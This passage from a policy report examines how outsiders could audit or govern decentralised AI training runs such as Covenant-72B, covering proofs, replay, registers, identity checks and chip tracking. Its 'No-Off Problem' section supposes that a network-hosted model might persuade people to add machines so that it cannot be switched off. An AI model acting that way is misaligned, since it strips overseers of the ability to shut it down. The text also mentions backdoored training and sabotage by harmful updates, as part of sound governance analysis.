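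*OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a complete model trained with a later version of RepOps that can also reproduce work spread over several machines. The model's developers publish a hash for every training step, and an outsider who repeats the whole run should get exactly the same model. They call it the first fully auditable open-source language model, although RepOps is proprietary. The main calculations ran several times slower than usual, which is partly why the developers trained the model on only about a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model.

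Verde guarantees a correct answer if at least one of the parties is honest. In an open network, one person might control both wallets and submit the same false result twice, leaving no dispute to investigate. Duplicating the work also takes more computing power. If Covenant-72B had given each portion of text to two contributors, its 20 places would have done the useful work of ten.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

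A zero-knowledge proof would let a contributor show that she had done a calculation correctly without revealing her data or asking anyone to repeat the work. Her software turns the calculation into a large set of equations, commits to all the intermediate values, and produces a short proof. If the result were false, the proof would almost certainly fail when checked. Checking the proof takes seconds or less, but producing it is very slow.

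*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews the best recent results. The VeriLoRA system takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove one step of LoRA fine-tuning on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step, and a laptop can check the proof of a full run in about 0.2 seconds. The two are hard to compare because the faster result has no stated model size.

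Covenant-72B's contributors trained all 72.7 billion parameters, which takes much more computation than a LoRA step. If proofs still took 1,000 times as long as the training, a contributor would need two weeks to prove one 20-minute round on the same hardware. It would probably take longer, because proving a single LoRA step on a 7-billion-parameter model already uses 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, which is manageable only because the software works through the model one layer at a time.

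Proofs may come to require much less computation. Xia and colleagues list a system from the company Attestable that can prove the output of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens a second on one H100. It proves that a particular model gave a particular answer, which is far easier than proving how the model was trained.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves a test result instead of the training itself, which avoids the computation needed to prove the training. The developer commits to a finished model, an auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves what loss the model gets on it. Proving the main calculations for 512 tokens took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The time does not depend on how long the training lasted. But the proof does not show the auditor anything about the training data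 or the computing used, and it would add little for Covenant-72B, since anyone can download that model and run the test directly.

### Could anyone replay Covenant-72B today?

An exact replay appears to be impossible with the files that Covenant AI has described publishing.

| What a replay needs | What exists for Covenant-72B |
|---|---|
| The shared model at the start of a round | Covenant AI published intermediate checkpoints, though perhaps not for every round |
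| The accepted updates | Contributors kept them in their own storage buckets and may have deleted them |
| Optimiser states and the values left out by compression | Contributors held these on their own machines |
| The training text | Most of it came from DCLM, a public collection |
| Each contributor's assigned text | In Templar's design, software derives it from a seed, the contributor and the round |
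| Code and random seeds | Contributors could change the standard code, and the report on the run mentions no archive of their versions or seeds |

The missing optimiser states are the most serious gap, because nobody can reconstruct a contributor's state without repeating her work from the time she joined.

An auditor might still be able to make a more limited check. If the accepted updates between two published checkpoints survive, the auditor could apply them to the earlier checkpoint and compare the result with the later one. This requires no training, but the auditor would need to know which updates the validator accepted and how the software scaled them. Even the complete set of updates would take up only about 210 terabytes. A match would show that the model came from the contributors' uploads and not from private training by the organiser, but it would not show how the contributors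 produced them.

The memorisation test requires even less, only that Covenant AI release the seed for the data assignments. An outsider could then check whether each published checkpoint predicts the most recently assigned text unusually well. If it does, that would support the company's account of which text it used and when. The test would not help verify the final chatbot training, which took place offline.

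### A laboratory's private logs

By contrast, a company that trains a model in its own data centre controls the code, the data order and every machine. It keeps records of its computing use and routinely saves checkpoints so it can resume after a failure. Outsiders can see this only if the company agrees or a law requires it, and the company could edit its logs before handing them over.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for governments to check a company's account of its training. Software built into each AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model parameters held in the chip's memory. The company would keep a full record of every training run, and inspectors would visit a random sample of chips and check that each snapshot matched one of those records. Governments would also track chip sales to prevent hidden stockpiles. This would connect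 a model to physical hardware, which neither Gauntlet's scores nor a replay can do.

The proposal is still a design, and Shavit lists several problems engineers would have to solve first. Manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, many without the necessary security features. The scheme also deliberately excludes consumer hardware. In an open run, inspectors would also have to find the contributors' chips, and no single company would have the full training record to compare with the snapshots.

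A laboratory could make its logs harder to falsify, without revealing their contents, by posting their hashes on a public ledger during training. Choi and colleagues suggest carrying out the inspection on an isolated computing cluster that both sides trust, to which the laboratory would supply its data and model only during the check. Covenant AI has much less to keep secret, since its model and most of its training text are already public, but it could not give inspectors optimiser states that only its contributors ever had.

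## Proposals for oversight of open training networks

A government could have learned most of what it needed about Covenant-72B by requiring Covenant AI to register the run. Identity checks would also have revealed contributors' names, but would have intruded more on their privacy. Registers and location checks for chips would mainly help with larger runs or with organisers who stay anonymous. Some supporters of open networks would resist all these measures because they think open training makes AI safer than leaving it to a few companies.

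### The case that open networks lower risk

*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) gives the fullest version of this argument. In Long's design, contributors receive shares in a model in proportion to the computing power they supply. The model stays divided among their machines, so nobody can download all of it. Using the model requires a credential, which contributors can sell.

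Long's first concern is concentrated power. If most schools used AI tutors built on a few companies' models, those companies' undisclosed choices would influence what children thought about politics and economics. In a shared network, the training data would be public and many owners would have a say in it. A small country could gain some influence over the model by contributing chips, whereas today it can usually only use one developed under another country's rules. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* also warns that "whoever controls the largest clusters controls the frontier."

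Long also expects open networks to ease the competition between AI companies, which tempts them to cut corners on safety. If a network had more computing power than any single company, rivals would do better to join it. Long cites Bitcoin as evidence that networks can grow this large. Its machines drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, some 70 times what the 350,000 H100s Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024 would use. But electricity is a misleading measure, because AI chips cost far more per watt than Bitcoin machines. Epoch AI calculates that the value of Bitcoin's entire network would pay for roughly one AI site of one gigawatt.

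The argument from transparency matters most for oversight. AI companies keep their training methods secret, so users can't tell whether somebody has deliberately taught a model to misbehave in certain situations. Long argues that everyone in an open network knows the design, the data and any later changes, and that this removes "this entire risk category".

The main objection is that a public recipe does not prove that anyone followed it. A Covenant-72B contributor could have trained on extra text without the validator noticing, and Teutonic's organisers have not named their datasets. A supporter could reply that outsiders can still examine more than they could at a private company, since they can download and test Covenant-72B's checkpoints. This is a good reply for Covenant-72B, but it would not apply to Long's own design, because no outsider could obtain the whole model.

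Long would keep the model locked inside a network so that any change requires its owners' agreement. When a company publishes a model's parameters, by contrast, anyone can remove its safeguards with a little extra training. Covenant AI gave up the protection of a locked model by publishing its own. Outsiders can examine a published model, but nobody can withdraw it, while a locked model stays under its owners' control and outsiders have to trust them. Long's case for lower risk relies on combining outside examination with owner control.

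Kryś and colleagues are more worried about open networks, but they see another benefit. Owners of private data, such as recordings from cars, might let a network train on it if the data never left their computers.

Several people who make the case for open networks stand to profit from them. Long works for Pluralis Research, a start-up that trains models over the internet and had raised $7.6 million by mid-2025, according to Kryś and colleagues. The Block reports that Sam Dare built Covenant AI on the conviction that no single entity should control AI training. He held enough of Bittensor's tokens to sell about $10.2 million worth as he left. Their arguments may still be right, but a regulator should expect these advocates to understate the drawbacks of open networks, just as a large AI company might understate the drawbacks of concentration.

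### The "No-Off Problem"

Long calls the main drawback the "No-Off Problem". A company can switch off its servers or disconnect a data centre, but a model that runs on a network keeps operating as long as enough machines stay online to hold it. The machines' owners earn money from the model and would lose income by leaving, and others may be eager to replace them. In the worst case, Long suggests, a model that could influence people might persuade them to add more machines. Long regards this as the most serious long-term risk of the approach.

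Long proposes sabotage as a partial answer. If a network checks only a sample of the work and confiscates the deposit of anyone it catches cheating, a government that thought the training was dangerous could join repeatedly, submit harmful updates and accept the losses until the run failed. This would stop working if the network could check every update almost perfectly and with little computation. Proofs of honest training, which an auditor would want, could therefore remove this way of stopping a dangerous run.

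The Christmas Day attack on Templar shows that sabotage can work, but also that developers can fix the weakness within days. Sabotage of this kind can only interrupt training, so it would not affect a finished model that people were already using.

Kryś and colleagues are concerned about decentralisation itself because it could remove the off switch. They accept that published models are already hard to recall. But running one for large numbers of people takes specialised chips, mostly in data centres, and a government can approach the companies that own them. A fully peer-to-peer network would supply the chips as well as the model, so governments would have no such companies to approach.

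Their objection applies to a kind of network that Covenant-72B did not use. Covenant AI could have stopped its run, and Bittensor's managers froze the whole network in 2024. Unchained's *Covenant AI calls Bittensor decentralization theatre, exits network as TAO falls 15%* reports Dare's allegation that Jacob Steeves also kept effective control of Bittensor's governing group. If that is true, one man could have shut the network down. That would reassure a safety regulator, but it would also contradict claims that the network shared power. Long counts shared governance as a benefit and the No-Off Problem as a drawback, but both arise because nobody can act alone.

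Later work added a concern about deliberate evasion. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes from a simulation that a determined developer could exceed existing compute thresholds by training on machines too scattered for the proposed monitoring rules to detect. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have proposed tight international limits on AI training. The paper recommends chip registers, surprise inspections and rewards for whistleblowers, on the theory that a scattered secret operation needs many staff, any of whom might report it.

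Whistleblowing is less useful against an open run. Covenant AI announced its run publicly, and its contributors knew very little about one another. An employee could still expose a firm that was secretly filling 12 of the 20 places, which people outside the firm would struggle to notice.

### Registering the run organiser

The simplest proposal is to make the organiser register before training starts. The form could ask for the organiser's legal name, the planned size of the model, the data, and who can stop the run. The EU already places some duties on whoever releases a model like Covenant-72B, but registration would give officials a contact months earlier. The dispute with Steeves is a reason to ask who controls the payments as well.

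In 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues proposed an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and allow those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP under monitoring. Covenant-72B's training run, at 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, would be in the monitored range.

Honest organisers would register while others hid behind a wallet address, and a register might even encourage hiding. But an open run has to attract strangers, and each contributor to Covenant-72B needed equipment that would cost about $96,000 to rent for the whole run. Covenant AI had trouble finding enough contributors even with its staff's names on the project, and an anonymous organiser would probably find it harder. Anonymity may not deter contributors, though, since people have invested billions in Bitcoin without knowing who created it.

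Critics of compute thresholds might accept light registration. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* is sceptical of using thresholds to impose real costs on developers, but accepts them as a temporary way to get the largest companies talking to the government. Requiring a short form with a contact name is closer to opening that conversation than to imposing real costs.

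### Identity checks by chip and storage companies

A second option is to make cloud companies verify their customers, as the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this as achievable in the near term. Coordination is the hard part, because each company sees only its own customers.

Deciding whom to check is difficult in a network of small contributors. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim suggested that providers could add up each customer's chip-hours, without looking at the customer's data, and react when the total reached a set fraction of a legal threshold. A Covenant-72B contributor who stayed for all 80 days would have used about 15,000 chip-hours and done about one-seventeenth of the training, or 0.03% of the 10²⁶ operations at which the American laws start to apply. A fraction low enough to flag this contributor would also flag a great many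 ordinary businesses.

Software that recognises what a server is doing would not help a provider much in finding customers who contribute to a training network. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a 95% success rate, on cooperative systems, at distinguishing AI training from other work, with lower accuracy when several providers share the training. But most people who rent eight B200s are probably using them for AI, so the provider would need to know which model the customer was helping to train.

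Privacy is the main objection to checking everyone. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that oversight of computing faces significant privacy obstacles even where it is technically possible. Checking storage accounts is a narrower alternative, at least for designs like Covenant-72B's, because contributors published the locations of their storage buckets for the network to use. The organiser could have accepted only buckets from accounts that a storage company had verified. This would have covered contributors who owned their servers without affecting the storage company's other customers, but it would also have let the company decide who could join a supposedly permissionless run.

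### Checks at payout

Piper, Wolf and Heiss (2025) point out in *Privacy-Preserving On-chain Permissioning for KYC-Compliant Decentralized Applications* that identity checks in crypto usually happen only when people convert between crypto and ordinary money. American and European exchanges already run these checks, which means much of this option already exists. An AI regulator mainly lacks the legal power to ask an exchange which of its customers earned tokens from a particular training run.

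The exchange would learn who sold the tokens only after the training, perhaps years later. It would miss a contributor who kept her tokens, sold them through another exchange that does not check customers' identities, or joined to sabotage the model and did not care about being paid. Supporters could fairly answer that few people can spend $96,000 on a server and never recover the money, so most serious contributors will eventually sell some tokens.

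A stricter version would withhold the reward until the contributor passed an identity check. This would be easy for a company like Macrocosmos, which sends payouts to users of its app. Bittensor's protocol pays wallets automatically, so someone would have to change the software. Either way, the check would link the contributor's name to a permanent public record of their earnings, a loss of privacy out of proportion to helping train a language model.

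### Proof of vetting without a name

Contributors could instead prove that somebody had checked their identity without revealing who they were. Piper and colleagues built a prototype for a crypto trading pool that must exclude certain people by law. Applied to a training run, it would work like this:

1. An issuer, such as a government agency or identity-checking company, examines the contributor's passport. It gives her a digital file that lists facts about her, such as her country and date of birth, and ties each fact to her public key. The issuer signs a hash of each fact.
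2. The run organiser publishes its conditions. It might require contributors to be adults and not to appear on a sanctions list.
3. The contributor's computer signs a fresh random number with her private key, to show that the file is hers. It then checks privately that the signature is valid, that the facts match the hashes and that they meet the conditions. From this it produces a zero-knowledge proof that every check succeeded.
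4. A program on the blockchain verifies the proof and the issuer's signatures on the hashes. If both are valid, it admits her wallet.

The network receives the proof, the hashes and the signatures, but not the contributor's name, birthday or the public key in the file. Borrowing a friend's file would not be enough, because she would also need the friend's private key.

On an ordinary computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, the prototype took about 20 seconds to prepare and produce a proof with 16 simple conditions, such as matching a country, and 85 seconds when the conditions concerned lists. Checking the proof cost between $7 and $21 on the Ethereum blockchain but no more than four cents on Polygon. Either amount would be minor for someone who pays $50 an hour for a server.

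This was a laboratory test with no real users, and the prototype was simpler in some ways than a real system would be. Its lists could hold only eight entries, whereas a real sanctions list has thousands. It also could not cancel a credential, for example after the issuer discovered a forged passport.

Its privacy is also incomplete. Piper and colleagues made the proof faster by having the blockchain check the issuer's signatures separately, which roughly halved the time for simple conditions. But if a contributor presents the same signed hashes twice, observers can link the two uses. An issuer that kept copies of the hashes could also match them to the contributor's name. Some governments might welcome this, because a court could then order the issuer to identify a saboteur. Contributors would need to know this before they joined.

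A more basic objection is that vetting a person does not show how she will behave later. She could pass every check and then submit a harmful update, or sell her credential along with its private key. Credentials would be more useful for limiting how many places one person can hold. A system could give each person one anonymous tag per run, so the organiser would notice if 12 wallets shared a tag. The prototype does not do this, and a firm could get around the limit by using 12 employees.

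### Registers and location checks for chips

A chip register would track hardware, whereas every option so far requires someone to identify a person or company. Owners would report when they acquired, sold or scrapped an AI chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide register that follows chips from the factory to the organisations that use them. The proposed register is part of a system for halting the largest training runs altogether, but a government could keep one for more modest purposes.

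Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement would require registration of any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. The recommended equipment for Covenant-72B contributors was eight B200s, which perform about 18,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, 14% above the limit. Every contributor with that equipment would have had to register, including those who owned their servers and had no cloud provider to check them.

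A location check would help officials find out whether a registered chip was still where its owner said. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in and sends it back. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that takes *t* seconds puts an upper limit on the distance *d*:

*d* ≤ *c* × *t* / 2

Here *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. A reply after two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer. Several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location.

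The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, estimates that in practice the location check is accurate to within about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). An unexplained delay of a fifth of a millisecond is enough to cause an error that large. The check could distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but perhaps not from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city just across the water.

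*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of less than $1 million over several years for a software-based location-checking system with several dozen servers. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". It concludes that location checks would give investigators useful leads but have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. CSET recommends combining the checks with physical inspections and making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after a resale.

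NVIDIA has begun to do some of this itself. On 30 November 2026 it said that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, but it gave no start date. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), the software verifies the identity and location of chips for audits by BIS. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI computing at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s a year earlier, so the system probably covers no more than 2% of the total.

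The Chip Security Act would go further by requiring a security mechanism on exported advanced chips. In mid-November it was one of three chip-security bills that might be added to the annual US defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said NVIDIA's staff had told him privately that they could do it. The company's announcement two weeks later makes his account easier to believe.

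The bill might not require electronic tracking. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, quotes a version that would give the Commerce Department up to a year to choose a mechanism, which could be periodic inspections. An owner who can predict an inspection has time to move the chips. The quoted version applies to chips exported or transferred abroad, so it would not cover a contributor who bought her server from an American dealer and kept it in the United States.

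Rahman rates a register with location checks as highly effective against private groups and moderately effective against governments, with a low burden on everyone else. These ratings are a judgement about how well a complete system would work. Rahman acknowledges that many chips already in use lack the necessary features, and a network that can mix old and new hardware could use those older chips for years.

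Even a complete system would not show which training run a chip was being used for. Officials could see that there was a server with eight B200s near Frankfurt, and perhaps who owned it, but not that it was helping to train Covenant-72B. If a cloud company owned the server, officials would still have to ask who the customer was.

### Leaving small runs alone

Governments could also decide that runs like Covenant-72B do not yet justify new rules. Kryś and colleagues say intervention may be unnecessary if open networks stay well behind the frontier and society develops adequate defences. Epoch AI estimates a 1,000-fold gap in computation, which suggests that open networks are still far behind.

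That gap measures how far open networks are behind the best models of the day, not whether their models are dangerous. Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation, and Rahman uses an estimate that training becomes three times as efficient each year. If that continued, a training run the size of Covenant-72B in March 2029 would produce a model as good as one trained with 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2026, an amount above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A network could therefore stay 1,000 times behind the frontier and still eventually pass any fixed level of danger.

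Supporters of waiting can reply, with good reason, that a network adds little risk if people can already download a better model. Kryś and colleagues recommend judging open networks by this added, or marginal, risk. Covenant-72B performed about as well as a model Meta released in 2023, so it added very little of it. *Beyond Training* describes a broader argument that capable published models have made control through cloud companies partly obsolete. If so, the case for checking contributors' identities is weaker at every size, because a person who wants a capable model does not need to join a training run.

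Waiting would be riskier if large companies stopped publishing their models. Kryś and colleagues note that open networks would then become a more important source of capable models outside any company's control.

### The options applied to Covenant-72B

| Option | Who would have had the duty | What officials could have learned | What they would have missed | Cost to privacy and openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
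| Register the organiser | Covenant AI | Who ran it, its planned size and who could stop it | Who the contributors were | Very low |
| Check chip and storage customers | Cloud companies and Cloudflare | Names on the server and storage accounts | Anyone using another person's account | High if companies check everyone, lower for storage alone |
| Check at payout | Currency exchanges | Who sold the tokens | Contributors who kept their tokens or sold them elsewhere | High, because a name joins a permanent record |
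| Require anonymous credentials | An issuer and Covenant AI | That each wallet's holder had passed a check | Names, unless the issuer disclosed them, and borrowed credentials | Low to moderate, but people without documents could not join |
| Register and locate chips | Chip owners and manufacturers | Roughly where about 160 chips were, and who owned them | Who rented the chips, and for which model | Moderate |
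| Leave the run alone | Nobody | What Covenant AI chose to publish | Everything else | None |

For a run of this size, registration gives the most useful information for the least intrusion. Contributors' names would have added little, because Covenant AI made nearly all the decisions a regulator might have wanted to question. Names would have been more useful if one firm held many of the places, but anonymous credentials could also have made that harder to hide.

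For a trillion-parameter model of the same design, each contributor would need about 111 B200s, nearly 16 times the limit in Scher and colleagues' proposed register. A cloud company could check customers of that size without troubling many small businesses, and officials would have fewer and larger sites to inspect. A design like IOTA's would reduce these advantages, because each machine could be too small for such a register to cover. Officials would then depend much more on finding whoever ran the program that assigned the work.
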